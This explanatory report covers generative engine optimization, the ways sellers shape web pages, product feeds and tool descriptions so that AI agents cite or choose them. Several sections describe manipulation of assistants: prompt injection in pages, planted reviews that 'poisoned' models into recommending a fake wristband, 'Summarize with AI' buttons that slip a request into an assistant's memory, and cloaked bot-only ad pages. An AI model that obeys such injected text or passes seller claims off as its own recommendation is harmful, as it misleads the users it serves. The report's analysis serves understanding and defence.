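# How companies optimize content, listings and tool descriptions to be chosen by AI agents

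## How AI agents choose pages, products and tools

A buyer agent is an AI system that chooses a web page, product, service or software tool for a user. The big chatbots already do this. ChatGPT, for example, searches the web, shows users products and calls outside software. The agent reads about the options but rarely tries the one it picks, and much of what it reads comes from sellers. A seller here is anyone who gains when the agent picks a particular option, such as a lamp maker, the publisher of a lamp review or the company behind an expense app.

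Sellers have therefore begun to write for AI agents. They shape web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it, a practice the industry calls generative engine optimization (GEO), a name from a 2023 academic paper. Merchants do much the same with product listings, and software companies do it with the short descriptions of their tools.

When someone asks an AI agent to find a good office lamp, buy it and log the expense, the agent has to make three choices. It must choose which pages to trust about lamps, then which lamp to buy, then which expense tool to call.

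### Which pages to trust

A language model could name a few lamps from its training alone, but an agent will usually search for current products. The standard method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten AI-search platforms, describes how a platform usually rewrites the question, retrieves candidate pages, reranks them, and has a model write an answer from the passages that remain.

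An agent first rewrites the user's request, so the user's own words often never reach the search engine. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about the latest cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then sends narrower queries after the first results come back. It can also use saved memories in the query. If a user in San Francisco has mentioned being vegan, a request for nearby restaurants may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". In Google's version, called query fan-out, the model issues several related queries at once, so a question about a weedy lawn also produces searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The lamp request might become "best desk lamp home office" plus a query about eye strain.

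So pages compete to match search queries that the user did not type. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press explainer, reports two analyses of these queries. Tomek Rudzki of Peec AI, which sells GEO measurement, looked at 5 million of them from April 2026. Grok sent the most, an average of 6.8 per prompt, compared with 2.1 for ChatGPT and 1.4 for Perplexity. ChatGPT added the word "best" to about 15% of its queries. The consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan examined 27 ChatGPT conversations, and in 21 of them the first search named a brand that the user had not mentioned. Brands in those queries appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the retrieved pages. The sample is small, and a brand that the model already favored might well have reached the answer anyway. Still, agents sometimes seem to make part of the choice before they open a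 page.

Retrieval is ordinary web search. A search system matches each query against its index, the stored copy of the pages it has crawled, and returns candidates. Google uses the same index and core ranking systems for its AI answers as for its normal results, and a page must be eligible to appear in the normal results with a snippet to appear in the AI answers. A reranker then scores the candidates again (for relevance and credibility, according to Liu and colleagues), and the best passages go into the model's context, the text available to it as it writes.

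The written answer cites pages by linking to them as sources. Rijo reports that ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of 3,554 retrieved pages, or roughly 110. Platforms also differ a lot in how many citations they show. Liu and colleagues counted an average of 12.6 per question for ChatGPT, 6.5 for the Chinese assistant Qwen and 52.2 for Grok. An answer can link to a page without using its claims. An agent endorses a seller's claim or product when it presents it to the user as its own recommendation, which is more valuable to the seller than a citation alone.

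The pages about lamps come from the manufacturer, a magazine that tests lamps, strangers on a forum, and publishers of "ten best desk lamps" lists, many of whom earn a commission when a reader buys through their links. Each gains something from a citation, whether traffic, commission or a sale. The agent can read the text of all these pages, but it does not always get reliable information about who is behind them.

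### Which lamp to buy

Product information reaches an agent by two routes, one of which is the listing page that human shoppers also see. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's shopping research feature reads retailers' product pages directly and cites them. A browser agent, which operates a web browser for the user, may work from screenshots, the page's underlying structure, or the accessibility tree, an outline that browsers prepare for screen readers. Google lists all three in its advice to site owners. On a typical marketplace page, the merchant supplies the title, description and photographs, customers are supposed to supply the reviews, and the marketplace decides the badges and the order of the results. The order matters because agents often favor an option for its place in the list, which researchers call position bias.

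The other route is the data feed, a file that a merchant sends to the agent's operator with one row for each item on sale. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* has nine basic fields that every row must fill:

- an item ID, a title, a description and a web address;
- the brand, the seller's name and a main image;
- the availability and the price.

Some of these fields leave merchants little room for salesmanship. Availability takes one of five set values, and the price is a number with a currency code. Merchants have more freedom in writing the description, though OpenAI asks for factual, plain text and suggests a limit of 5,000 characters, or perhaps 800 words. Merchants can also send promotions with their feeds, according to OpenAI's *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT*. Those who use the shop platform Shopify don't need to send anything, because ChatGPT already has their product data through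 Shopify's catalog.

OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists the inputs ChatGPT uses to select products: structured data such as price and description, other third-party content, the model's own response before it considers any new search results, and OpenAI's safety and product policies. The weights depend on the request, so if a user gives a budget of $30, the selection leans more on price. OpenAI also says that the product results are not ads and that its partnerships do not influence them. That rules out one kind of bias, but the selection still depends partly on what sellers wrote, because their text is among the inputs.

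ChatGPT may shorten a merchant's title and description in its own words, so the merchant's claims can appear to be ChatGPT's. It may also put a label such as "Budget-friendly" or "Most popular" on the product's picture. OpenAI warns that these labels are not verified statements and that it does not verify reviews or ratings either. A user who sees "Most popular" cannot easily tell whether the label is based on sales figures or marketing copy.

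Several shops may stock the same lamp, so ChatGPT also ranks the shops. The factors it uses include availability, price, quality and whether the shop is the maker or main seller of the item. The user typically sees the first merchant's price first, which may not be the lowest. The lamp's maker profits whichever shop comes first, but the shops are competing for the order. For Shopify stores, the buyer checks out on the merchant's own site, according to OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*.

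### Which expense tool to call

A language model only produces text, so to act it writes a request to use a tool, which is a function in an outside program. The software around the model carries out the request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives tools from different companies a common format for these requests (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A company that wants agents to use its expense software runs an MCP server, a program that answers two main kinds of request, one to list its tools and one to run a particular tool.

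The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself, on the strength of the user's prompt and the context. What the model has to go on is the tool's definition, which has three main parts:

- The name is a short identifier, say `log_expense`. It has to be unique only within one server, so two rival expense companies can use the same one.
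- The tool description is a short text in plain language, written by the tool's provider, on what the tool does and when to use it.
- The input schema is a formal list of what the tool needs to receive. For an expense, that might be an amount, a currency, a date and a category.

Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers, calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". Its example of a poor description is "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The good version adds which exchanges the tool covers, what currency it returns, when an agent should call it and what it will not provide. Adding these details is legitimate, because an agent with only the poor version would have to guess them.

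Agents and their developers find tools in a registry, a directory or store. The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025, and the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025) describes its contents as "self-reported information" from the people who maintain the servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, a publisher has to prove ownership of the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, and the registry's maintainers can remove spam and malicious entries. They leave code scanning to the sites that host the code, and ratings and curation to the marketplaces that build on the registry's data. So an agent may have good evidence that a description comes from a given expense company, but the ownership check doesn't show whether the description is accurate.

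A large catalog adds a search step. Tool definitions take up space in the model's context, and Anthropic reports that its models choose less accurately with more than 30 to 50 tools loaded at once. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes a remedy: the agent first searches the catalog's names, descriptions and arguments, then loads only the three to five tools it needs. The expense tool's description therefore helps it get onto the shortlist and then get chosen from it, much as a web page has to get through retrieval and then through reading.

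Providers write the descriptions of their own tools. They also earn traffic when agents pick those tools, "so listings double as advertising", as Wang (2026) writes in *Advertising to Agents*. OpenAI, which operates agents, encourages the comparison in *Optimize Metadata*, where it tells developers to "treat metadata like product copy", begin a description with "Use this when…" and test it against a fixed set of prompts. The set should include prompts that another tool should handle, so that developers can check that their own tool isn't chosen for them. Users have one formal safeguard at this stage, since Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. But being asked whether to run an expense tool doesn't help the user judge whether another tool would have been better.

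### Facts and sales talk in one stream

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. That sequence includes the user's request, the operator's instructions, the lamp reviews, the merchant's 800 words and the definition of `log_expense`. Anthropic explains that when a developer supplies tools, the company's software combines the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions into one system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. A tool definition written by an outside company therefore appears in the same block of text as the developer's instructions.

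The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that prompt injection is hard to fix because language models don't distinguish between data and instructions. Inside the model, "there is only ever 'next token'". *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes a similar flaw in the telephone network, which once carried switch commands on the same line as voices, so callers could give commands by whistling the right tones. In the 1980s, a new standard called Signaling System 7 stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel, but language models have no separate channel for instructions.

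Both of those sources are about prompt injection, which is text in outside content that someone has written as an instruction to the model reading it. Sales talk is harder to deal with in one respect. Even if engineers found a way to keep commands and data apart, "a world-class lamp" and "800 lumens" would both arrive as data, because neither is a command. A person discounts the first phrase partly because it is on a billboard or the speaker works on commission. An agent receives that context only as more text, if at all. Developers can label who wrote what and train a model to be wary of praise, but these measures only make it less likely to be swayed. Wang compared the two kinds of claim directly on two small OpenAI models, which had to choose between pairs of tool listings. Adding a checkable specification, such as the grid resolution of a weather forecast, won a tool about as many picks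 as adding one superlative. The superlative did 3.2 percentage points better with one model and 0.4 points worse with the other, both within the margin of error. Larger models may well do better at telling the two apart.

### What changed from search engine optimization

Search engine optimization (SEO), the practice of getting a page to rank high in search results, is decades old. Google says that SEO best practices still apply to AI answers because those answers rely on the same ranking systems. Optimizing for AI agents and SEO share most of their early steps. They differ at the end, where a search engine used to give a person a ranked list and leave the rest to them.

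Someone looking through search results for a desk lamp might recognize a magazine's name, skip the entry marked as an ad, open three tabs and close the one that was obviously junk. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* presents the product as a way to avoid this tedious work of "multiple searches and digging through links". But the work was also a check on sellers, who could use tricks to rank high but still had to convince a person. A buyer agent does the ranking and much of the evaluation itself, so text that sways the agent may not have to convince anyone else.

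When people chose from a list themselves, many clicked the first link and looked no further, whereas an agent can read forty reviews and a full specification sheet. How much users lose when an agent chooses for them therefore depends on how much of the list they can still see. With pages, they see some of it as citations they can open. With a product such as a lamp, they usually get a short row of options to compare. When an agent calls a tool to log an expense, it may show no list at all, and the user may never learn that there were other tools.

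## Where honest description ends and manipulation begins

Tailoring text to a buyer agent is not wrong in itself. A lamp maker helps the agent by adding the lamp's brightness to a listing, but not by hiding a command in a web page. Most of what sellers do falls between these two, and people in the trade disagree about which practices are fair.

### Five kinds of persuasion

Most techniques fall into one of five groups, which run roughly from harmless to hostile:

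1. Clearer true information. The lamp maker states that the lamp gives 800 lumens, or moves that fact to the top of the page.
2. Praise that makes no checkable claim, such as "a world-class lamp". Nobody can prove it false.
3. False claims. The listing says 800 lumens, but the lamp gives 400.
4. Planted content, meaning posts, reviews or pages that a seller publishes or pays for and that pass as independent evidence. The maker might praise the lamp on a forum while posing as a customer.
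5. Instructions addressed to the model, or prompt injection. The page tells the agent to recommend the lamp but gives it no reason to.

The techniques are ordered by how far they depart from describing the product, not by how much harm they do. A false claim about a medicine can do more damage than a fake forum post about a lamp.

Disclosed paid placement concerns who paid for a text and who knows about it, so it doesn't belong on this scale. An ad can consist of accurate specifications or empty praise. ChatGPT and Google both label their ads clearly and keep them apart from the answer, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The next ad market may be built for machines*, so users can discount them.

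Disclosures on other people's pages are less likely to reach the user. Reputable review sites disclose their commissions on the page, but AI answers almost never include that notice (Pachal 2026, *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*). A study of 106,758 citations, covered by Rijo (2026) in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, found that about a quarter of the cited pages disclosed affiliate or paid ties, and that 86% of the answers cited at least one such page. The study's author sells article placements and so benefits if brands believe that commercial pages get cited.

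### Three tests for manipulation

The simplest test is whether a statement is true. This rules out the false listing for the 400-lumen lamp, but it can't be applied to instructions, because a command to recommend a lamp is neither true nor false. It also allows a forum post that gives the correct brightness but is signed by an invented customer.

Another test is whether the text raises selection only when the product suits the user. Aleyda Solis, who founded an SEO agency, drew this distinction in February 2026 between brands that "deserve to be shown" for a question and brands that don't. Researchers could measure this by running an agent with and without the text, on requests that the lamp suits and requests that it doesn't, and comparing the fraction of trials in which the agent picks the lamp. OpenAI already tells tool developers to do something similar by testing prompts that another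 tool should handle.

Fit is close to what users care about, but some honest text fails the fit test. Suppose two lamps both give 800 lumens, but only the more expensive one's listing says so. The agent may pick that lamp even for a user who would be better off with the cheaper one. The maker who stated the brightness has done nothing wrong. Another problem is that a hidden command passes the test if the lamp it promotes happens to be the best one, which sellers tend to believe about their own products.

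The last test is openness, meaning whether the user would still accept the recommendation after seeing what the seller did, including who wrote the text and why. Authorship matters because a good fake review looks fine until the reader knows who wrote it. This test catches invented customers and hidden commands, but it misses honest mistakes. A maker who sincerely but wrongly believes that the lamp gives 800 lumens would pass, even though the user would get a dimmer lamp than described.

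Judging a method by whether users would accept it if they saw it can also rule out honest content, because the answer depends partly on how much they dislike advertising. Pachal cites a survey by the marketing company Contently in which two-thirds of readers said they had felt deceived when they realized a brand had sponsored an article or video. Some of those articles were presumably accurate and labeled as sponsored.

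### Companies that rank themselves first

A company that makes lamps can publish a list of the ten best lamps and put its own at the top. The SEO consultant Lily Ray describes these "self-promotional listicles" as one of the most effective ways to influence AI answers (Ray, in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*). The marketing agency Seer Interactive found many SEO agencies hosting pages such as "15 best SEO companies" on their own sites, with their own names first.

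Nearly all the figures on how common this is come from companies that sell SEO or GEO services. Ahrefs, which sells SEO software, examined 26,283 pages that ChatGPT used as sources and found that recently updated "best" lists were the most prominent type (Allsopp, 2025, *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*). Another vendor, Ultra SEO Solutions, gives Ahrefs' figure for such lists as 43.8% of sources. That figure covers "best" lists of every kind, including those by independent reviewers. But the BBC reporter Thomas Germain, interviewed in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, gave about 44% as the share of cases in which ChatGPT cites a company that ranked itself first.

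Self-ranking lists probably make up a much smaller share. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* looked at 232,000 citations of lists about software, where self-promotion is common, and found that about 11% went to lists that ranked their publisher's own products. On ChatGPT, the figure was about 4%. Peec AI saw no decline between December 2025 and February 2026, but Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports a 30% fall in a single month, based on more than 2 million citations. Both could be right, because Peec AI covered only software.

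A citation may not help the company whose page is cited. Ray argues that Google now seems to separate the pages it cites from the brands it recommends, so a company's list can promote the rivals listed further down.

Self-ranking is a hard case because the seller does it openly. "Best" is too vague to be false, and the product may well suit the user. Anyone who opens the page can see who published it and discount the ranking, but few people open it. Pachal cites Pew Research Center tracking in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of visits. Self-ranking therefore passes the openness test if the standard is what users could find out, but usually fails if the standard is what they are likely to see. The second standard seems better when people use an agent to avoid opening the pages.

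### The hot-dog champion

Germain had tried the same method with a claim that was plainly false. He wrote an article on his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which ranked him first in a South Dakota contest that never happened. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* gives his winning total as 7.5 hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, or at least not as quickly.

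He had picked an easy target, since hardly anyone else had written about the subject. In PPC Land's (2026) account of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, compares a model to a human expert, who is easier to sway on topics they know little about.

A rival's failure supports the same conclusion. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* published an article ranking herself first, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. By then the BBC had run his story and several blogs had picked it up. Germain thinks this coverage helped him, even though he wrote in the BBC article that the contest was invented.

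When Gizmodo checked, Google's AI Overview had stopped naming Germain, and ChatGPT traced the story to a "misleading or humorous source". The fix may have been narrow, because when the host searched for the traffic cops who are best at Hula-Hooping during the *Scientific American* interview, the AI Overview listed officers Germain had made up for another article.

A hot-dog ranking costs nobody money, but Germain also found AI falsely describing a cannabis gummy brand's products as "free from side effects". For hair transplant clinics in Turkey and gold retirement accounts, the AI results drew on press releases from the companies they recommended. The truth test rules out the gummy claim but may well allow the press releases, since a company can write one in which every sentence is accurate and still leave out every better clinic.

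### Borrowed voices and an invented wristband

Some agencies place praise for a seller on other websites, because the seller's own site is an obvious place for it. The *Journal* investigation, published in January 2026, described how First Page Sage, a firm that began in SEO, does this. To make a client the top answer for "What's the best hot tub for sciatica?", the firm gets the phrase "highest-rated for sciatica" onto at least ten websites, typically those of its other clients.

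"Highest-rated" sounds like a fact, but it is hard to test for truth because it doesn't identify any ratings. It is easier to judge the case by openness. If an agent finds ten blogs that agree, it has some reason to believe them, but that reason disappears once the user learns that one agency arranged all ten.

The method has limits. One client wanted ChatGPT's answers to indicate that the company wasn't based in China, but major news outlets had already reported where it came from. "We can't fight against that," said the firm's chief executive, Evan Bailyn. The number of agencies doing this is unknown, and the sites have a reason not to publicize the arrangement.

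China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed how far planted content can go without any real product behind it. Its annual consumer-rights program on March 15, 2026 featured the Apollo-9, a smart wristband that did not exist. According to China Media Project (2026), an industry insider created it at CCTV's request, using GEO software sold openly on a Chinese e-commerce platform. The software produced reviews by fictional customers, and invented experts promoted the wristband. (Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, says that the broadcaster's own reporters created the product.)

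The claims about the wristband were deliberately absurd. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) quotes "black hole-level battery life" and "quantum-entanglement sensors". Even so, Caixin Global (2026) reports that just over ten fake articles were enough for two AI models to rank the wristband highly within days.

The Apollo-9 fails all three tests, so it is an easy case morally. But it is more worrying evidence than the hot dog example, because real companies sell smart wristbands and real customers review them. The models recommended the fake product even though they had plenty of genuine material.

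The day after the broadcast, a video creator repeated the trick with another invented product, according to the blogger aritang. Models now correctly identify the Apollo-9 as fake, but aritang attributes this to the news coverage, which has become the main source on the subject. Most planted products will never get national coverage that corrects the false claims.

CCTV also found companies offering, for a fee, to turn clients' advertisements into what look like authoritative "standard answers" from AI, according to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026). Chinese media call the abusive form of GEO "poisoning", and Caixin Global distinguishes it from a benign form.

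### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies had added a second request, to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it saves the company's request among the user's memories, and the request may influence its advice weeks later on a different subject.

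The words reach the assistant as if the user had typed them, so there may be little to indicate that they came from a seller. Those memories could also influence the agent before it reads any pages, since ChatGPT can draw on them when it writes search queries.

Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and law. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. The most extreme prompts put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools marketed as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". Adding one to a website takes about as much effort as installing a plugin.

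Microsoft's count of 31 companies is based on attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviors in its own assistant, Copilot. The count is probably a minimum, because it covers links in email and the same buttons also appear on ordinary web pages.

This case is easier to judge than planted praise. The companies offered a button that promised a summary and hid in it a request to remember them. A user who clicked it wanted a shorter article, and an honest seller could have stated the second request on the button. The saved memory also remains whether or not the company suits the user's next question. The truth test doesn't settle the case, because the company may be trustworthy and a request to remember it is neither true nor false.

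### Pages that only bots can read

At an advertising festival in Cannes in June 2026, executives from *Time* and Axios described how they were turning their prominence in AI answers into something to sell, Ponsford (2026) reports in *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue*. Axios was offering its know-how. Its chief revenue officer, Jacquelyn Cameron, said that language models often use only the top 30% of an article, which suits Axios because it puts the most important facts first. Putting those facts first is among the most innocent forms of GEO because it also helps human readers.

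*Time* shows human visitors its normal web pages and gives approved AI bots a stripped-down text version of each one. Mark Howard, the chief operating officer, said that *Time* was creating branded content specifically for the text versions. It was also working on a product that would never appear on the web, which he described as "just marketing to the bots."

On July 28, *Time* began placing ads on the pages it serves to roughly 70 AI agents, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). The first buyers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute. The ads are questions and answers about the brand, with a "sponsored content" label that names the advertiser (Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*). *Time* sells one ad per page at a premium price, with no guarantee that any of the ad will appear in an AI agent's answer.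 Mobian, the ad-tech company that makes the ads, later asks AI search engines the same questions to see how their answers changed.

Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, tested the system by requesting the same pages while posing as different programs. A web browser and Google's search crawler got the normal page. Bots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity got the text version, and about a quarter of the pages in the sample carried an ad. On those pages the ad came before the journalism and made up 41% to 70% of the document. One of Ally's headings, "What bank is best for everyday spending and saving?", reads like a question someone would ask a chatbot.

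In *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, Schmalbach (2026) opened the human version of the pages that showed ads to AI bots and found no mention of Ally. Schmalbach also reported that *Time* blocks two of OpenAI's bots, but this is probably wrong, because Lane first got the same result and then traced it to the testing software.

Perplexity, which licenses *Time*'s content, called the ads deceptive. Howard replied that they are "the most transparent and cleanest way" to present the information to an AI crawler. He has a point about transparency to the agent, since the ads carry a label that no rule required.

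The user may not see the label, because search systems often split long pages into chunks and retrieve only some of them. Lane points out that the label appears only once, at the top, so a chunk from the middle contains the bank's praise of itself and *Time*'s name but no disclosure. Even if an AI system retrieves the label, Fast Company Middle East notes, no settled standard requires the system to show it to the user. The bank's facts may all be accurate, but the bank is paying for *Time*'s authority, and a user who mistook the answer for *Time*'s journalism would probably want to know that it came from an advertisement. *Time* could fix part of the problem by repeating the label beside every question and answer.

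There is little evidence so far that such ads change many answers. A preprint, *When Bots Browse*, tested 17 formats for an ad or recommendation on ten AI agents, and the content failed to surface in 87.6% of the combinations of format and agent. Half the agents missed even a visible recommendation in the text of an article. *Time*'s ads might do better because they are plain text near the top of the page and use the wording of likely questions.

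Other publishers may soon follow *Time*. The startup Oasy sells bot-only advertising as a product for every publisher, according to The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026). Google's search engine has long punished sites for cloaking, or showing its crawler a different page from the one people see. *Time* gives Google's crawler the ordinary page. It is unclear whether AI companies will adopt a similar rule, and publishers who copy *Time* are betting that they won't.

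### Who sells AI visibility

Companies sell GEO in several forms:

- Agencies such as First Page Sage shape what other websites say about a client.
- Software companies measure how often AI answers mention a brand. Adobe and Amplitude both launched tools for this in late 2025, joining specialists such as Peec AI.
- Distributors place sponsored articles on other sites. One of them, Stacker, tells brands that more mentions on third-party websites bring more AI visibility, according to Axios' *GEO drives new brand-media deals* (2026).
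- Publishers sell their own standing with AI systems. Digiday lists Axios, Forbes, Future, *Time* and *The Washington Post*, and Digiday's *How a German publisher JV is turning LLM visibility into a premium* describes a similar product in Germany.

Digiday's *As AI search grows, a cottage industry of GEO vendors is booming* describes a rush of new vendors and some doubt within the industry about whether they are legitimate. Reliable figures for total spending are scarce, and most of the available numbers are traffic data from companies with something to sell. PPC Land collects several examples. The analytics company Similarweb counted more than 230 million visits a month from chatbot links by September 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Bailyn says that 44% of referrals to First Page Sage's clients now come from AI. Ahrefs found that AI search accounted for 0.5% of visits but 12.1%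 of signups. If that is even roughly typical, appearing slightly more often in AI answers is worth a lot of money, which helps explain why sellers pay for unproven methods.

The industry's figures also tend to become exaggerated as people repeat them. Muck Rack, which sells public-relations software, found that "earned media", meaning coverage that a brand didn't pay for, accounted for 84% of AI citations, and journalism for 27%. At the Cannes event, an executive from a marketing company told publishers that "84% of AI citations are publishers". Publishers who use that figure in a sales pitch overstate their share roughly threefold.

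Some insiders doubt that people selling AI optimization have much special knowledge to offer. John Mueller of Google warned in August 2025 that the harder someone pushes new acronyms for AI search, the more likely they are to be "just making spam and scamming". That October, the founder of Lorelight, a tool for tracking brands in AI answers, shut it down. The brands that did well in its data had good content, a strong reputation and mentions in respected publications, and none seemed to have succeeded through a trick that worked only on AI.

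## Rewriting pages so that AI answers cite them

A seller's most direct option is to edit its own pages. Common advice is to add statistics, expert quotes or a list of frequently asked questions. The first evidence for such edits came from a 2023 experiment, in which the most effective ones raised a page's visibility by about 40%. Later tests have mostly found smaller effects, and suggest that much depends on whether the AI system finds the page at all.

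### The experiment behind the 40% figure

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) coined the term and ran the first large test. They collected 10,000 queries, named the set GEO-bench, and saved the text of the top five Google results for each query. GPT-3.5 then answered each query from its five pages, with citations. The researchers had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, chosen at random, and generated the answer again with the other four unchanged.

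"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" tested nine kinds of rewrite. Four added material to the page (statistics, quotations, references, or keywords from the query). The other five changed only the style, making the text simpler, more fluent or more authoritative, or using more technical terms or more unusual words.

To measure visibility, they counted the words in the sentences that cite a page and gave earlier sentences more weight:

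$$\text{visibility}_i = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_i} |s| \cdot e^{-\text{pos}(s)/n}}{\text{total words in the answer}}$$

Here *S<sub>i</sub>* is the set of sentences that cite page *i*, |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(*s*) is its place in the answer and *n* is the number of sentences. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that they add up to 100% across all the pages in an answer.

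Suppose an answer about desk lamps has four sentences of 25 words, and each cites a different page. The first sentence cites a magazine and has a weight of *e*<sup>−1/4</sup>, or 0.78. The last cites the lamp maker and has a weight of *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.37. After the weights are rescaled to total 100%, the magazine has 35% of the visibility and the lamp maker 17%, although their sentences are the same length.

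Unedited pages scored 19.3% on average, close to the even share of 20% among five pages. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2%, adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, and making the writing more fluent raised it to 24.7%. Keyword stuffing, an old SEO technique, lowered it to 17.7%. The widely cited 40% improvement is the relative gain from 19.3% to 27.2%, which means the average page's share of the answer rose from about a fifth to just over a quarter. On Perplexity, a real AI search engine, the relative gain from quotations was about half as large, with the score rising from 24.1% to 29.1%.

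In one of the paper's examples, a language model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a page about robots and jobs without giving a source, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Adding a real figure gives readers clearer information, but a seller who copies the method and lets a model supply the figure may well be publishing a false claim.

### Later tests of the same rewrites

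*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) repeated most of these rewrites on a new set of about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents covering retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. This set is separate from GEO-bench, which several later papers also use. The paper measured how many places earlier the model cited a document after the rewrite, rather than counting words.

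With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject brought a statistically significant gain. All three were for products and came from two methods that the team had added: putting a summary at the top of the document, and combining the 2023 rewrites into one. None of the 2023 rewrites brought a significant gain by itself. Adding statistics seemed to hurt debate pages, which the model then cited 0.8 places later on average. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method brought a significant gain.

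The summary did best, but it moved retail products up by only 0.36 places on average. It left the position unchanged in 61% of cases and worsened it in about 13%. By comparison, placing a retail product first in the model's context moved it up by 2.77 places. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO still matters more than rewriting for AI. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of SEO, because no SEO technique can guarantee first place.

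Puerto and colleagues attribute the large difference between the two teams' results to the measures they used. In the lamp example, if the answer's last sentence grew from 25 words to 50, the lamp maker's visibility would rise from 17% to 28%, even though the answer would still cite the company last. A rewrite can therefore succeed by the first measure and fail by the second.

They also argue that the 2023 results agree with theirs once position is taken into account, but this is less convincing because, for quotations, the position-adjusted score rose almost exactly as much as the plain word count did. The two studies also used different models and documents, which may explain part of the gap.

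### Repairing a page instead of restyling it

A page's position in an answer matters only if the answer cites it at all. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the share of queries for which the answer cites the page. They tested 204 web pages with 40 queries each, giving GPT-4.1-mini five retrieved pages plus the page under test for every query.

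The model cited the unedited page 56.6% of the time. Adding statistics raised this to 60.5%, and adding quotations raised it to 59.0%. When the model had to choose its evidence before writing, both edits did slightly worse than no edit. Southern (2026), in *Adding Stats & Quotes Barely Moved AI Citations, Study Finds*, reported the same pattern in December, probably based on this study.

Some general rewrites did better. Simplifying the language raised the rate to 71.1%, and keyword stuffing, the worst method in 2023, slightly outperformed adding statistics or quotations. A seller who relied on the 2023 ranking would have chosen the wrong methods.

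The researchers also examined why engines don't cite some of the pages they retrieve. They used a language model to classify the reason in 949 pairs of pages, where an engine had retrieved both pages for the same query but cited only one. Human annotators agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample.

| Why the engine skipped the page | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The page lacked the information the query needed | 65.5% |
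| The engine could not load or read the page properly | 23.6% |
| The information was there but poorly presented | 5.4% |
| Something outside the page, such as a better-known source | 5.5% |

In a typical case of missing information, an engine retrieves a page about British tax deadlines for a question about American ones. Adding quotations or changing the tone will not fix that. Most general rewriting changes presentation, which accounted for only about one failure in twenty.

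Tian and colleagues built AgentGEO, a system that diagnoses why a page was skipped by comparing it with a competitor's page that was cited. It then makes a small repair and tests the page again. This raised the citation rate to 79.5% while changing about 5% of the content. The final test used queries the system had not seen, so it had not simply fitted the page to a few known questions.

The case for general rules is stronger with AutoGEO, a system that learns them by comparing large numbers of pages. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports that it increased visibility by up to 51% over the strongest of the older rewriting methods. In Tian and colleagues' test, it reached a citation rate of 68.8%, well above the rates for adding statistics or quotations. But it rewrote most of the page, and on five of ten topics its edited pages did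 worse than unedited ones.

Some pages stayed uncited whatever the researchers did. AgentGEO added descriptions, prerequisites and learning outcomes to a university's page about a machine learning course, but the model still cited Coursera when asked for the best online machine learning courses.

### What cited pages have in common

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) tracked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for 90 days through their developer APIs, whereas laboratory tests measure how a model responds to pages that researchers supply. Their main dataset covers 651 questions on home internet service in the United States, with about 143,000 answers and 396,000 citations. A smaller one covers software for architecture and engineering firms.

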